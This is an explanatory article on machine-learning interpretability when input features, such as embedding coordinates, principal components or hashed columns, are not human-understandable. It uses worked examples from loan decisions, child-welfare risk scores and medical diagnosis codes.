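# Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations when the input features are not human-understandable

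## What makes a model interpretable, and what makes an input opaque?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its predictions. A model is a formula or procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. A training algorithm usually fits it to many past cases with known outcomes. The facts, called input features, are represented as numbers or categories. A model that estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested again may need only two features, age and number of earlier arrests. A model that sorts photographs may have millions, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour.

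Research on interpretability has focused mostly on the form of the model, such as its depth and how many rules or terms it contains, and less on the features. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) searched 19 leading conferences and journals from 2015 onwards and found 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, against more than 13,000 that discussed features in machine learning. Only 30 of the 106 offered any definition. In their experience building prediction tools for social workers, surgeons and security analysts, models are "only as interpretable as their features".

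### Readable models and black boxes

An interpretable model is restricted in form so that a person can follow it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete model of this kind, a rule list that the CORELS algorithm extracted from criminal records in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

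Other kinds of model are readable in a similar way. A decision tree tests one condition at a time and branches on the result. A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the weights are small whole numbers, the model is a scoring system like those doctors use at the bedside. In one that Rudin reproduces, two or more prior arrests add a point, release at 40 or older subtracts one, and the total runs from −1 (a 12% risk of arrest within three years) to 4 (95%). A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so the effect of age, for example, can rise and then level off, but it still adds up separate contributions that a reader can inspect one by one.

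The restriction can be part of the training itself. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error on the training cases by at least one percentage point. Rudin is careful to say that no single restriction suits every field, and a short list of rules would be an odd thing to demand of a model that reads X-rays.

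A black box is a model that people cannot follow. According to Rudin, the model may be too complicated, as neural networks with their long chains of arithmetic tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret. Publishing a large neural network would not make it interpretable. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but apparently not complicated. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

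Complicated models are usually given a post-hoc explanation, an account of the trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin's example is "people who have been delinquent on current credit are more likely to default". Many such explanations are attributions, which give each input a share of the responsibility for a prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes an attribution method for a model that checks factual claims. The method deletes or masks each word in turn, measures how much the output changes, and highlights the words that changed it most, perhaps "Rodney", "California" and "USA". It can be applied widely because it doesn't alter the model.

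### Three kinds of transparency

"Interpretable" covers several properties that need not come together. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take in the whole model at once and, given the inputs and parameters, work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. The Florida rule list easily meets this standard. A model's type doesn't guarantee simulatability, since a linear model with thousands of terms or a very deep tree may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. A tree with thousands of branches is too large to take in at once, even though each prediction follows only one path through it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call such a tree transparent but not interpretable until someone reduces it to a few short rules.

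*Decomposability* means that each part of the model, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, has an intuitive explanation. A branch in a medical decision tree, for example, might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with opaque inputs lacks this property. Lipton notes that decomposability "requires that inputs themselves be individually interpretable", which rules out some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". Understandable inputs don't guarantee a correct reading, though. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether old age, infancy and immune deficiency are also among the features, so someone who reads that weight in isolation could draw the wrong conclusion.

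*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, while deep neural networks have no comparable guarantee. The proof does not depend on what the features mean, so a three-term linear model trained on meaningless columns is still algorithmically transparent. A person could also calculate its output by hand, but could not say what the quantities in the calculation represent.

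### Four kinds of opaque input

An input feature is opaque when its audience cannot connect its value to anything they know about the world. This happens in at least four ways, some much easier to fix than others.

The simplest opaque input is a coded or anonymised column. Zytek and colleagues give two examples, a feature labelled x12 and one labelled M_miss_DOB, which means that the mother's date of birth is missing. The underlying quantity may be ordinary, but the label hides it, either through carelessness or because the data's owner wanted to protect someone's privacy. Usually someone still knows what the label means.

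Engineered quantities are numbers that a developer computes from familiar ones because the model performs better with them. For example, few people could say whether a log humidity of 4.1 (the natural logarithm of 60) means a muggy day. Principal components are even harder to interpret. Each is a weighted sum of many original columns, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible in a few numbers. One component may combine income, age and distance from the nearest hospital in proportions that match no familiar concept.

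In a raw signal, each number is easy to read but means nothing on its own. The brightness of one pixel, for example, doesn't show whether a photograph contains a dog. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish tabular data, where each feature is "a meaningful predictor of the output on its own", from images, sound or text. They ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Lipton seems to take the opposite view in the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which treats raw features as intuitively meaningful and counts them in favour of deep networks over linear models with engineered inputs. The two views are closer than they look, because people who can't make sense of a single pixel can still make sense of a picture, so a highlighted patch of an image shows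 them where to look.

No such fallback exists for a learned embedding, a list of numbers with which a neural network represents a text, an image or some other item. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of embeddings in search, text classification, topic modelling and retrieving documents for chatbots. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to produce them for text. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and a pooling step, such as averaging, merges these lists into one of fixed length. The network is then trained further on pairs of texts, so that texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, get a high similarity score and mismatched texts get a low one. The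 score is normally the dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, or the cosine, which is the dot product adjusted for vector length.

This recipe does not assign a meaning to any coordinate. The training objective depends on the embeddings only through the similarity score, which stays the same if the whole space is rotated. Suppose two texts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6. Rotating both by about 37 degrees gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), whose dot product is also 0.6. The second text's first coordinate has gone from 0.6 to zero without changing the score, so that coordinate can hardly have stood for "mentions a price". *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learn embeddings and a prediction layer together, where rotating the embedding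 coordinates can leave every prediction unchanged.

An embedding encodes meaning, but not along its individual dimensions. Words of praise may well lie close together, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) observes, yet no single dimension is likely to represent positive sentiment. Even if a researcher worked out what a dimension meant, retraining from a different random start could lose that meaning, as Zobnin (2017) points out in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*.

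Some training methods fix the axes. Matryoshka training requires the first few coordinates to be useful on their own, then a longer initial set, and so on up to the full length. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that, for a simple linear network, applying this requirement at every length can remove all rotational freedom except sign flips. In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits, a coordinate's typical size closely tracked its usefulness for telling the digits apart (a rank correlation of 0.96). Training this way gives the coordinates a fixed order of importance, but it doesn't identify what each one represents.

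Older text representations had coordinates with known meanings. In a bag-of-words representation, each number is the count of one word, but Opitz and colleagues note that this method cannot match a sentence with its paraphrase and does poorly on standard tests. This weaker performance is the main reason people use embeddings even though they are harder to interpret. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) still describe ordinary text embeddings as difficult to interpret. Their paper is part of a line of work that replaces the coordinates with answers to yes/no questions such as "Is it about health?".

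### Opaque to whom?

The definition of an opaque feature includes an audience because the same number can be clear to one person and meaningless to another. Zytek and colleagues distinguish the developers who build a model from the decision makers who use it and the people it affects, who often know neither machine learning nor the field. A column labelled x12 may be clear only to the developer who created it. Experts may also prefer data that most people can't read. The security analysts in the study by Zytek and colleagues preferred raw network logs to the summary features that the developers had computed from them.

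A feature written in ordinary language can still be opaque. In the child-welfare project that Zytek and colleagues describe, social workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse, along with the contributions of individual features. The model was a linear regression on more than 400 features, all chosen by hand and written in English, yet most of the confusion and distrust came from the features. The social workers had trouble with wordings like "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another feature was easy to read, but one expert could not see why having two parents with missing dates of birth should lower the estimated risk.

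Embedding coordinates are at the most opaque end of this range, because even the developer doesn't know what each one means. Much of what a large network computes on the way to its output is opaque for the same reason. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

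### Faithful and convincing explanations

When people cannot read a model, they depend on explanations, which can be good in two senses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who believes such an explanation of a defendant's risk score may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

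Better user decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model reached those answers. Human raters can't judge faithfulness by inspection either, since anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead test the explanation against the model, for example by erasing the inputs it ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes, but such tests are disputed. Sun treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility, and spends part of the thesis checking whether existing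 measures of faithfulness are reliable.

Rudin argues for using interpretable models instead of separate explanations, because an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" itself needs checking. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Opaque inputs add a difficulty that was not the main concern of either side. A three-term formula on embedding coordinates is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, but readers can't judge whether it is plausible because it mentions nothing they know. Making the formula understandable requires adding a readable layer, which also needs checking because the opacity may simply have moved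 into whatever computes that layer. For any task with opaque inputs, we therefore need to ask whether an interpretable model is possible and, if not, whether an explanation of the black box can be trusted.

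## Is a simple model on opaque inputs still interpretable?

A common way to classify texts is to run each one through an embedding network and fit a linear classifier to the results. A lender might do this with the letters people send in support of loan applications. The network turns each letter into 768 numbers, and the classifier approves the loan if their weighted sum is above zero. If the inputs were income and debt, most people would call the classifier interpretable.

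The obvious way to explain a linear model's decision on an embedding is to list each coordinate's share of the score, which is its weight times its value. (Shapley values, a popular attribution method, give the same shares if the comparison point is an embedding of zeros.) The shares add up exactly to the score, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

### The same model on different axes

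Suppose a letter has the two-dimensional embedding z = (3, 1) and the classifier has the weights w = (2, −1). The score is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. The first coordinate contributes 6 and the second contributes −1, so the second coordinate seems to be evidence against the applicant.

Rotating both lists by 45 degrees changes the embedding to about (1.41, 2.83) and the weights to about (2.12, 0.71). The letter, the score of 5 and the decision stay the same, but the shares are now 3 and 2, so the second coordinate now counts in the applicant's favour.

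This works for any rotation and any number of coordinates. A rotation matrix R multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity matrix, so

(Rw) · (Rz) = wᵀRᵀRz = wᵀz = w · z.

A model with weights Rw on inputs Rz therefore makes the same prediction for every letter as a model with weights w on inputs z. In the two-coordinate example, rotating the axes can change the first coordinate's contribution to any value between about −1.04 and 6.04, with the second coordinate contributing the rest of the total of 5.

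One could rotate income and debt in the same way, but the original axes would still be more meaningful, because people measure income and debt separately and know what each one is. Embedding coordinates have no such advantage if rotating them leaves the network's training objective unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that for word embeddings, any invertible linear transformation, not just a rotation, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if the weights that follow undo it, so "it doesn't make sense to analyze basis directions", meaning the individual coordinates.

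### Why fewer coordinates don't help

Shortening a long formula makes it easier to understand if its terms are familiar. If the lender forced the classifier to use only ten of the 768 coordinates, a loan officer could memorise the formula but would know no more about what coordinate 212 stands for. The model would still lack what Lipton calls decomposability.

Even the number of terms depends on the axes. If we rotate the example by about 27 degrees instead of 45, the weights become (2.24, 0) and the embedding becomes (2.24, 2.24), so the whole score of 5 comes from one term. Any linear classifier has only one nonzero term if the first axis points along its weight vector, so the number of terms can't measure how well anyone understands it.

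When a method selects coordinates during training, the ones it keeps can depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. The lasso, for instance, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, that sum is 3 on the original axes and about 2.83 after the 45-degree rotation, although the two models behave identically. Training with this penalty on rotated embeddings would therefore generally produce a different classifier.

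Good accuracy with a few coordinates doesn't show that the task depends on those particular coordinates. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted random coordinates from the output of six text encoders and tested the rest on 26 tasks. Removing up to half of the coordinates reduced retrieval and classification performance by less than 10%. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that some embeddings still work well for classification with only their first several coordinates, though retrieval suffers more. When so many subsets work about equally well, the one a selection method picks is weak evidence of what the task requires.

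### Some networks have preferred axes

The rotation argument assumes that nothing in the network or its training favours the original axes. Often something does, and researchers then call those axes a privileged basis. The usual cause is an activation function, a simple nonlinear step applied to each number separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. Rotating the numbers first would change which ones become zero. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes experiments with activation functions built around unusual axes, in which the network's internal values clustered around those axes rather than the standard ones.

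Early evidence from image networks suggested that single units are about as meaningful as random combinations of units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate each and found the two sets similarly coherent. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a more systematic test. They took 256 units from a late layer of a scene classifier and counted how many distinct visual concepts, such as lamps or wheels, had a matching unit. After a random rotation of the layer's axes, the count fell by 80%. The rotated network was just as accurate, because the next layer could undo the rotation exactly. The single units were therefore meaningful because of the particular axes that training had found.

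Something similar holds inside language models. Each transformer layer applies an activation function to its neurons, mixes their values, and adds the result to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates of the mixed output, and with a better attribution method, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the contexts in which a neuron fires most strongly are about as coherent as those for features learned by a separate network trained for interpretability, but that neurons mix several meanings at lower activations.

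These results don't carry over directly to the lender's classifier, because text embeddings usually come from the end of the residual stream, after the mixing. Some axes there are special, although in theory none should be. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed this in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which a random choice of axes would have spread thinly over all of them. The researchers then trained versions of the model with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. The extreme values disappeared from the stream and these versions performed just as well, so the model evidently didn't need its preferred axes.

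Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each parameter separately, makes some axes special. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this by training one small model with Adam and again with plain gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. Their measure of extreme values, which should be near zero when no axis is special, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Newer models may differ, because the developers of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek have adopted another algorithm, Muon, according to *DGA-Muon* (2026). Muon adjusts its steps along directions of a whole weight matrix instead of parameter by parameter (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). That ought to weaken the preference for particular axes, but developers usually combine Muon with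 Adam for some parameters, so the effect on embeddings is hard to predict.

A coordinate can also have an identifiable role in how a network works without giving a loan officer a reason to refuse a loan. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the coordinates with the most extreme values in the last layer of eight models. In Pythia-12b, 36 of the 5,120 coordinates met their criterion. Setting those 36 to zero cut the accuracy of next-word prediction from 43.0% to 34.3%, while doing the same to 36 random ones changed almost nothing. In most of the models, the outlier coordinates made the model more likely to predict common words such as "the" and "a".

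### Do single coordinates of embeddings mean anything?

Direct tests on word embeddings give little evidence that individual coordinates are interpretable. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) lists the words with the largest values on individual coordinates of two popular sets of embeddings. The words for one coordinate included "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational", and those for another included "leukemia", "enterprises" and "wingspan".

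In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) measured the coherence of embedding coordinates with an intruder test. Annotators saw the four top words at one end of a coordinate, plus one word from elsewhere, and had to pick the word that didn't belong. On ordinary word2vec coordinates they were right 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they agreed on the same wrong word more often (120 cases) than on the right one (90). Their success rate rose to 42% after a linear transformation chose new axes, so the embeddings evidently contained directions that were easier to interpret than the original coordinates.

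The best evidence that a simple model on sentence embeddings can still be interpretable comes from Karwa and Singh's *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025). They generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each of several properties. One pair for negation, for example, was "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful." They then ranked the 768 coordinates of each embedding by how reliably each coordinate separated the two versions. In the BERT model, coordinate 544 shifted visibly when a sentence was negated. For most properties, a classifier using fewer than 12 coordinates reached 95% of the accuracy it achieved with all 768.

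However, none of their three evaluations repeats the search on randomly rotated embeddings, so it is hard to say how much the original axes contributed. A rotation would spread the effect of "not" across many coordinates, but a search through 768 of them would still find the few where the effect happened to be largest. The labels are also imprecise. The top coordinates for negation distinguished sentences like "She passed the exam" from "She failed the exam" with almost 90% accuracy, so "negation" may be too narrow a label.

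Researchers can test for preferred directions before they name any. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) does this for CLIP, a model that embeds images and text, by comparing its embeddings with what one would expect if no direction were special. The test detected structure that depends on rotation, but the paper then rotates the embeddings to bring it out, so the original coordinates were apparently not the best ones for interpreting it. Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee meaningful coordinates either. Talukder and colleagues show that the usual version, which trains only selected lengths such as 2, 4 and 8, leaves the coordinates within each block free to rotate. Anyone who says that coordinate 212 means "financial distress" should therefore have to show that this label fits better than labels found by the same search on rotated axes.

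### Transparency without comprehension

Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. They start from an earlier definition of explainability as reasoning applied to transparent information in a given context, which includes what the audience already knows. The model supplies the information, but a person or an algorithm then has to reason about it. For example, they call a sparse linear model on complex embeddings inherently transparent but no longer interpretable, with "any form of reasoning offering little help".

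Cutting an oversized decision tree down to a few rules makes it readable because each condition refers to something familiar. A linear model on opaque inputs is already short, but readers don't know what its numbers refer to in the world, and they can't work that out from the weights.

The argument is conceptual, and Sokol and Vogt are not quite consistent about what transparency includes. Elsewhere in the paper they count comprehensible features as part of it, which would make the model on embeddings only partly transparent, but this doesn't affect the practical point. They also cite a study in which people looking at a decision tree tended to assume that the top feature was the most important, which isn't always true. If people misinterpret a diagram whose labels they understand, they are likely to read too much into "coordinate 2: −1".

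A linear model on opaque inputs is still of some help, because people can reason with the facts about it that are the same on every set of axes.

### What a linear model on embeddings still offers

Anyone who has the weights and the embedding can recompute the score exactly, so an auditor can confirm that the lender applied the same formula to everyone. This helps protect against error and favouritism, but it can't show whether the formula is sensible.

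We can also calculate in advance how a change in the embedding affects the score. If the embedding moves by d, the score changes by exactly w · d. The weight vector in the example has length 2.24, so a move of length 0.1 can't change the score by more than about 0.22, and the letter's embedding would have to move at least 2.24 to flip the decision. But these guarantees don't limit how far a small edit to the letter moves the embedding. A developer can get round this by editing the letter, embedding it again and comparing the scores, but an applicant who is told only that the embedding should move 2.24 units won't know what to write.

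The lender can check the classifier's stability without naming the coordinates, by retraining it on different samples of past letters and measuring the angle between the weight vectors or counting how many decisions change. Lists of the ten most important coordinates are a poor substitute because they change with the axes. If the supplier replaces the embedding network, only the decisions remain comparable. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the choice of axes matters to a network but that no unique set is required for the same accuracy, so two networks with preferred axes may have different ones. An applicant can challenge a refusal that becomes an approval when the lender retrains on another sample of the same data, whatever the coordinates mean.

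Developers can learn more by comparing whole directions. They might subtract the average embedding of letters that don't mention a missed payment from the average of those that do, and then calculate how much the score changes along the resulting direction. The result doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and it relates to a concept people can name. *ConceptBasis* (2026) treats such directions as useful but points out that correlated data skew them. If the letters that mention missed payments come mostly from younger applicants, the direction will partly measure youth. Developers can reduce this problem by using pairs of letters that differ only in the sentence about the payment.

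Comparison with past cases may be the most useful of these for the applicant. When training penalises the sum of squared weights, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training embeddings. Suppose the weight vector in the example is the embedding of an approved letter, (3, 0), minus that of a refused one, (1, 1), which gives (2, −1). The new letter's dot product is 9 with the approved letter and 4 with the refused one, so its score is 9 − 4 = 5. Unlike the coordinates' contributions, the 9 and the −4 stay the same under any rotation of the embeddings. A real classifier would spread the score over thousands of past letters, so the lender would have to pick out the most influential ones.

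These tools are enough for a developer to reproduce decisions, find instability and test specific suspicions. A person refused a loan needs a way to contest the decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton discusses European rules under which people should be able to contest automated decisions, and concludes that a useful explanation must make falsifiable claims and offer a way to dispute them. "Coordinate 2 counted against you" fails because its truth depends on the choice of axes. "Your letter resembles this one, which we refused" is better, since the applicant can point out that the other borrower had defaulted twice. But neither the developer nor the applicant can learn from the classifier why the embedding network placed the two letters close together.

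## When can opaque numbers be translated back into familiar terms?

In tabular data, the origin of opaque numbers is often known. For example, a bank analyst may have computed them from income, debt and other ordinary columns. If the computation was linear and the analyst kept the formula, the bank can rewrite a linear model in terms of the original columns without changing any prediction.

### Undoing a known formula

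Suppose the lender replaces income and debt with two principal components:

PC1 = 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt

PC2 = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × debt

Both original columns are in standard units, so 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The trained model gives PC1 a weight of 1 and PC2 a weight of 0.5. Substituting the two formulas gives

score = 1 × (0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt) + 0.5 × (0.6 × income + 0.8 × debt) = 1.1 × income − 0.2 × debt.

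An applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1 has components of 1 and 2, and both versions of the model give a score of 2. Only the rewritten version shows that income counts for much more than debt. Someone who looked at PC2 alone might think that debt helps, because debt has a positive sign in PC2.

This works for any number of columns. If x is the list of original values and z = Px is the list of components, then

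w · z = w · (Px) = (Pᵀw) · x,

so Pᵀw gives the weights on the original columns. Each row of P contains one component's coefficients, known as its loadings. The algebra is the same as for rotating an embedding, except that one set of axes now has names. To express the result in money, the lender divides by the standard deviation. If that is €10,000 for income, a weight of 1.1 becomes 0.11 points per €1,000.

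The lender can translate the model without being able to recover anyone's income. If it kept only PC1, many combinations of income and debt would give the same value, but the model would still be exactly 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt. However, translation can make a model too long to understand as a whole, even when readers recognize every term. A model that uses one component of 400 columns has one term before translation and up to 400 afterwards. A developer who wants a short, readable model would usually do better to train a sparse one on the original columns.

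Many other preparation steps are just as easy to undo. In a decision tree, "log humidity above 4.1" means "humidity above 60". A linear model with a weight on log humidity is slightly harder to translate, because no single weight on humidity is equivalent. However, a curve can show the effect, and every doubling of humidity adds the same amount to the score. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such steps before showing features to users. In their forest data example, a standardised elevation of 0.784 becomes 3,179 metres. They complained in 2022 that many software libraries had tools for preparing data but none for undoing the preparation.

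### Where the translation fails

The formula for translating the features may exist but be secret. A well-known dataset for research on card fraud, which OpenML hosts, covers 284,807 payments by European cardholders over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. For confidentiality, its publishers replaced all the original features except the time and amount of each payment with 28 principal components, V1 to V28. A researcher could train a model with two short rules on V1 to V28 and not know whether the rules depend on the shop, the country or the card's history. Anyone with the loadings could immediately rewrite the rules in terms of the original features.

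Someone without the loadings could work them out from enough records in both original and transformed form. For example, two patches of forest are enough to decode standardised elevation. If 3,179 metres corresponds to 0.784 and 3,123 metres to 0.584, one unit is 280 metres and the average is about 2,960 metres. For components of 20 columns, 21 sufficiently varied records would be enough. Principal components therefore protect confidentiality only while the original records stay private. Publishers can have good reasons to keep them private, and two of the papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed found that uninterpretable features may be preferable where privacy matters.

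Hashed columns are harder to translate. A hash function turns a value, such as a merchant's name, into a code that nobody can practically reverse by calculation. Someone with a list of merchants could still hash every name and look for matches, unless the data's owner mixed in a secret key. Developers also use hashing to fit many categories into fewer columns. If a bakery and a casino end up in the same column, the model has one weight for both, and no lookup can separate them.

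With a non-linear encoder, the translation can fail even when the lender knows the full formula. For example, an encoder might output income minus debt, or zero if the difference is negative. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, each extra unit of debt lowers the output by one until it reaches zero. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 3, the output is already zero, and more debt doesn't change it. No single pair of weights on income and debt describes both cases. A person could write out the two cases for this encoder, but a neural network may combine thousands of such steps, which gives too many cases to list.

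Even a perfect inverse would be of limited use for texts and images. Inverting the embedding of a loan applicant's letter would return the letter, which isn't divided into named features, such as "financial distress", that could each be given a weight.

### When the original features are confusing too

Returning to the original columns helps only if they make sense to the people who use them. Zytek and colleagues list several properties a feature may need, depending on its audience, and six of these affect whether a translation succeeds.

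| Property | What it requires | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the audience knows | x12 |
| Human-worded | The wording that the audience finds most natural | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that people can reason about | log(humidity) |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe it is related to the outcome | A car's colour, for predicting its top speed |
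| Trackable | A link to the raw data behind it | A sensor reading that software filled in without marking it |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute it from the raw data | "Test grade over time", which could be a trend or a difference |

Human-worded features are always readable, and simulatable features are always trackable. A feature can be predictive without being meaningful, as color would be in a dataset where the faster cars happened to be red. Developers can reword a feature or link it to its source after training, but they can make sure it is meaningful only by choosing it carefully before training.

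In the child-welfare project, most of the confusion came from the features. Zytek and colleagues spent a year working with the social workers who decide which reports to investigate, and with social scientists who checked the model for fairness. They also ran formal user studies with the social workers. The developers had trained the model with a lasso penalty and built its features from demographic data, criminal records and earlier referrals.

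Some features were hard to understand because of their wording. Linear models can't take a category such as gender directly, so developers usually turn it into several true-or-false columns, a step called one-hot encoding. Zytek and colleagues reversed this on screen, replacing "gender is male: TRUE" with "gender: MALE". The social workers also preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE", and they relied on age groups that matched stages of child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. There was also too much to read, so the team suggests combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into a single count.

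Better wording can't resolve users' doubts about whether a feature is related to risk. The social workers didn't see what a family's food aid had to do with abuse, and the missing dates of birth had similarly puzzled one expert. Such doubts may be justified, since a missing date could reflect how an office keeps its records rather than anything about the family. In that case, the explanation has helped the expert find a possible fault that a friendlier display would hide if it left the feature out. Zytek and colleagues don't compare decisions made with the old and new wording, so their experience is better evidence of what confuses people than of how much the remedies help.

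Their other four projects suggest that some users need more abstract features while others need data closer to the original. People who design and teach online courses wanted broader concepts, such as "participation", instead of separate counts of videos watched and homework attempted. In a project on complications after heart surgery, six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years of experience found some summary features harder to interpret than the signals behind them. They often found a patient's pulse over time more useful than its mean. The security analysts also preferred raw logs, because they needed to see which internet addresses a suspicious computer had looked up. In satellite monitoring, the experts wanted to know which readings were real and which the software had filled in.

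Broader concepts can make an explanation less accurate. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points for each referral for physical abuse and 0.1 for each referral for emotional abuse. Three referrals could then add 1.5 points for one child and 0.3 for another, and the combined count wouldn't explain the difference. The count is exact only if the model gives every type the same weight. Zytek and colleagues also warn that a developer could deliberately hide the effect of race by including it in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". Undoing a linear transform avoids these risks because the score stays the same in every case.

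### Medical codes as a middle case

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Code S52.001A, for example, stands for a type of forearm fracture. Clinicians can look up any code, but there are so many that models struggle to learn from them. Developers can put the codes into broad groups and record only whether the patient has a diagnosis in each group. This is readable but loses detail. They can also use an embedding such as ICD2Vec, which represents each code as 1,024 numbers based on its written description. This preserves more information, but people can't interpret the individual numbers.

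Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026), in *xMICD*, combine the two. They represent each clinical group by its most central code in the embedding, which they call an anchor, and measure how similar each of the patient's codes is to every anchor. For each code, they rescale the similarities so that the closest anchor gets 1 and the most distant gets 0. The patient's value for a group is the highest rescaled similarity to that group's anchor among their codes.

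Suppose a patient has two codes and there are anchors for heart, lung and kidney disease. The first code's similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which become 1, 0.5 and 0. The second code's are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which become 0.5, 1 and 0. Taking the higher value for each disease gives 1 for heart, 1 for lung and 0 for kidney. The patient gets the maximum for lung disease although the second code was only weakly similar to that anchor.

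The researchers tested the method on 418,490 emergency visits to a hospital in Boston and on intensive-care records from many American hospitals. They trained boosted trees (XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees) and a neural network. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

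| Input features | Emergency, critical outcome: trees | Emergency, critical outcome: network | Intensive care, death: trees | Intensive care, death: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw codes | 0.861 | 0.774 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
| Yes/no for each ICD group | 0.839 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.780 |
| ICD2Vec embedding | 0.893 | 0.901 | 0.833 | 0.835 |
| xMICD with the same groups | 0.893 | 0.864 | 0.841 | 0.824 |

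With boosted trees, the named features matched the embedding on the emergency data, but with the neural network they scored almost four points lower. Whether the named features are worth using also depends on the number of codes. Raw codes took up 25,383 columns in the emergency data, counting current and earlier diagnoses separately, but only 811 in the intensive-care data. On the intensive-care data, boosted trees did just as well with the raw codes, which need no translation.

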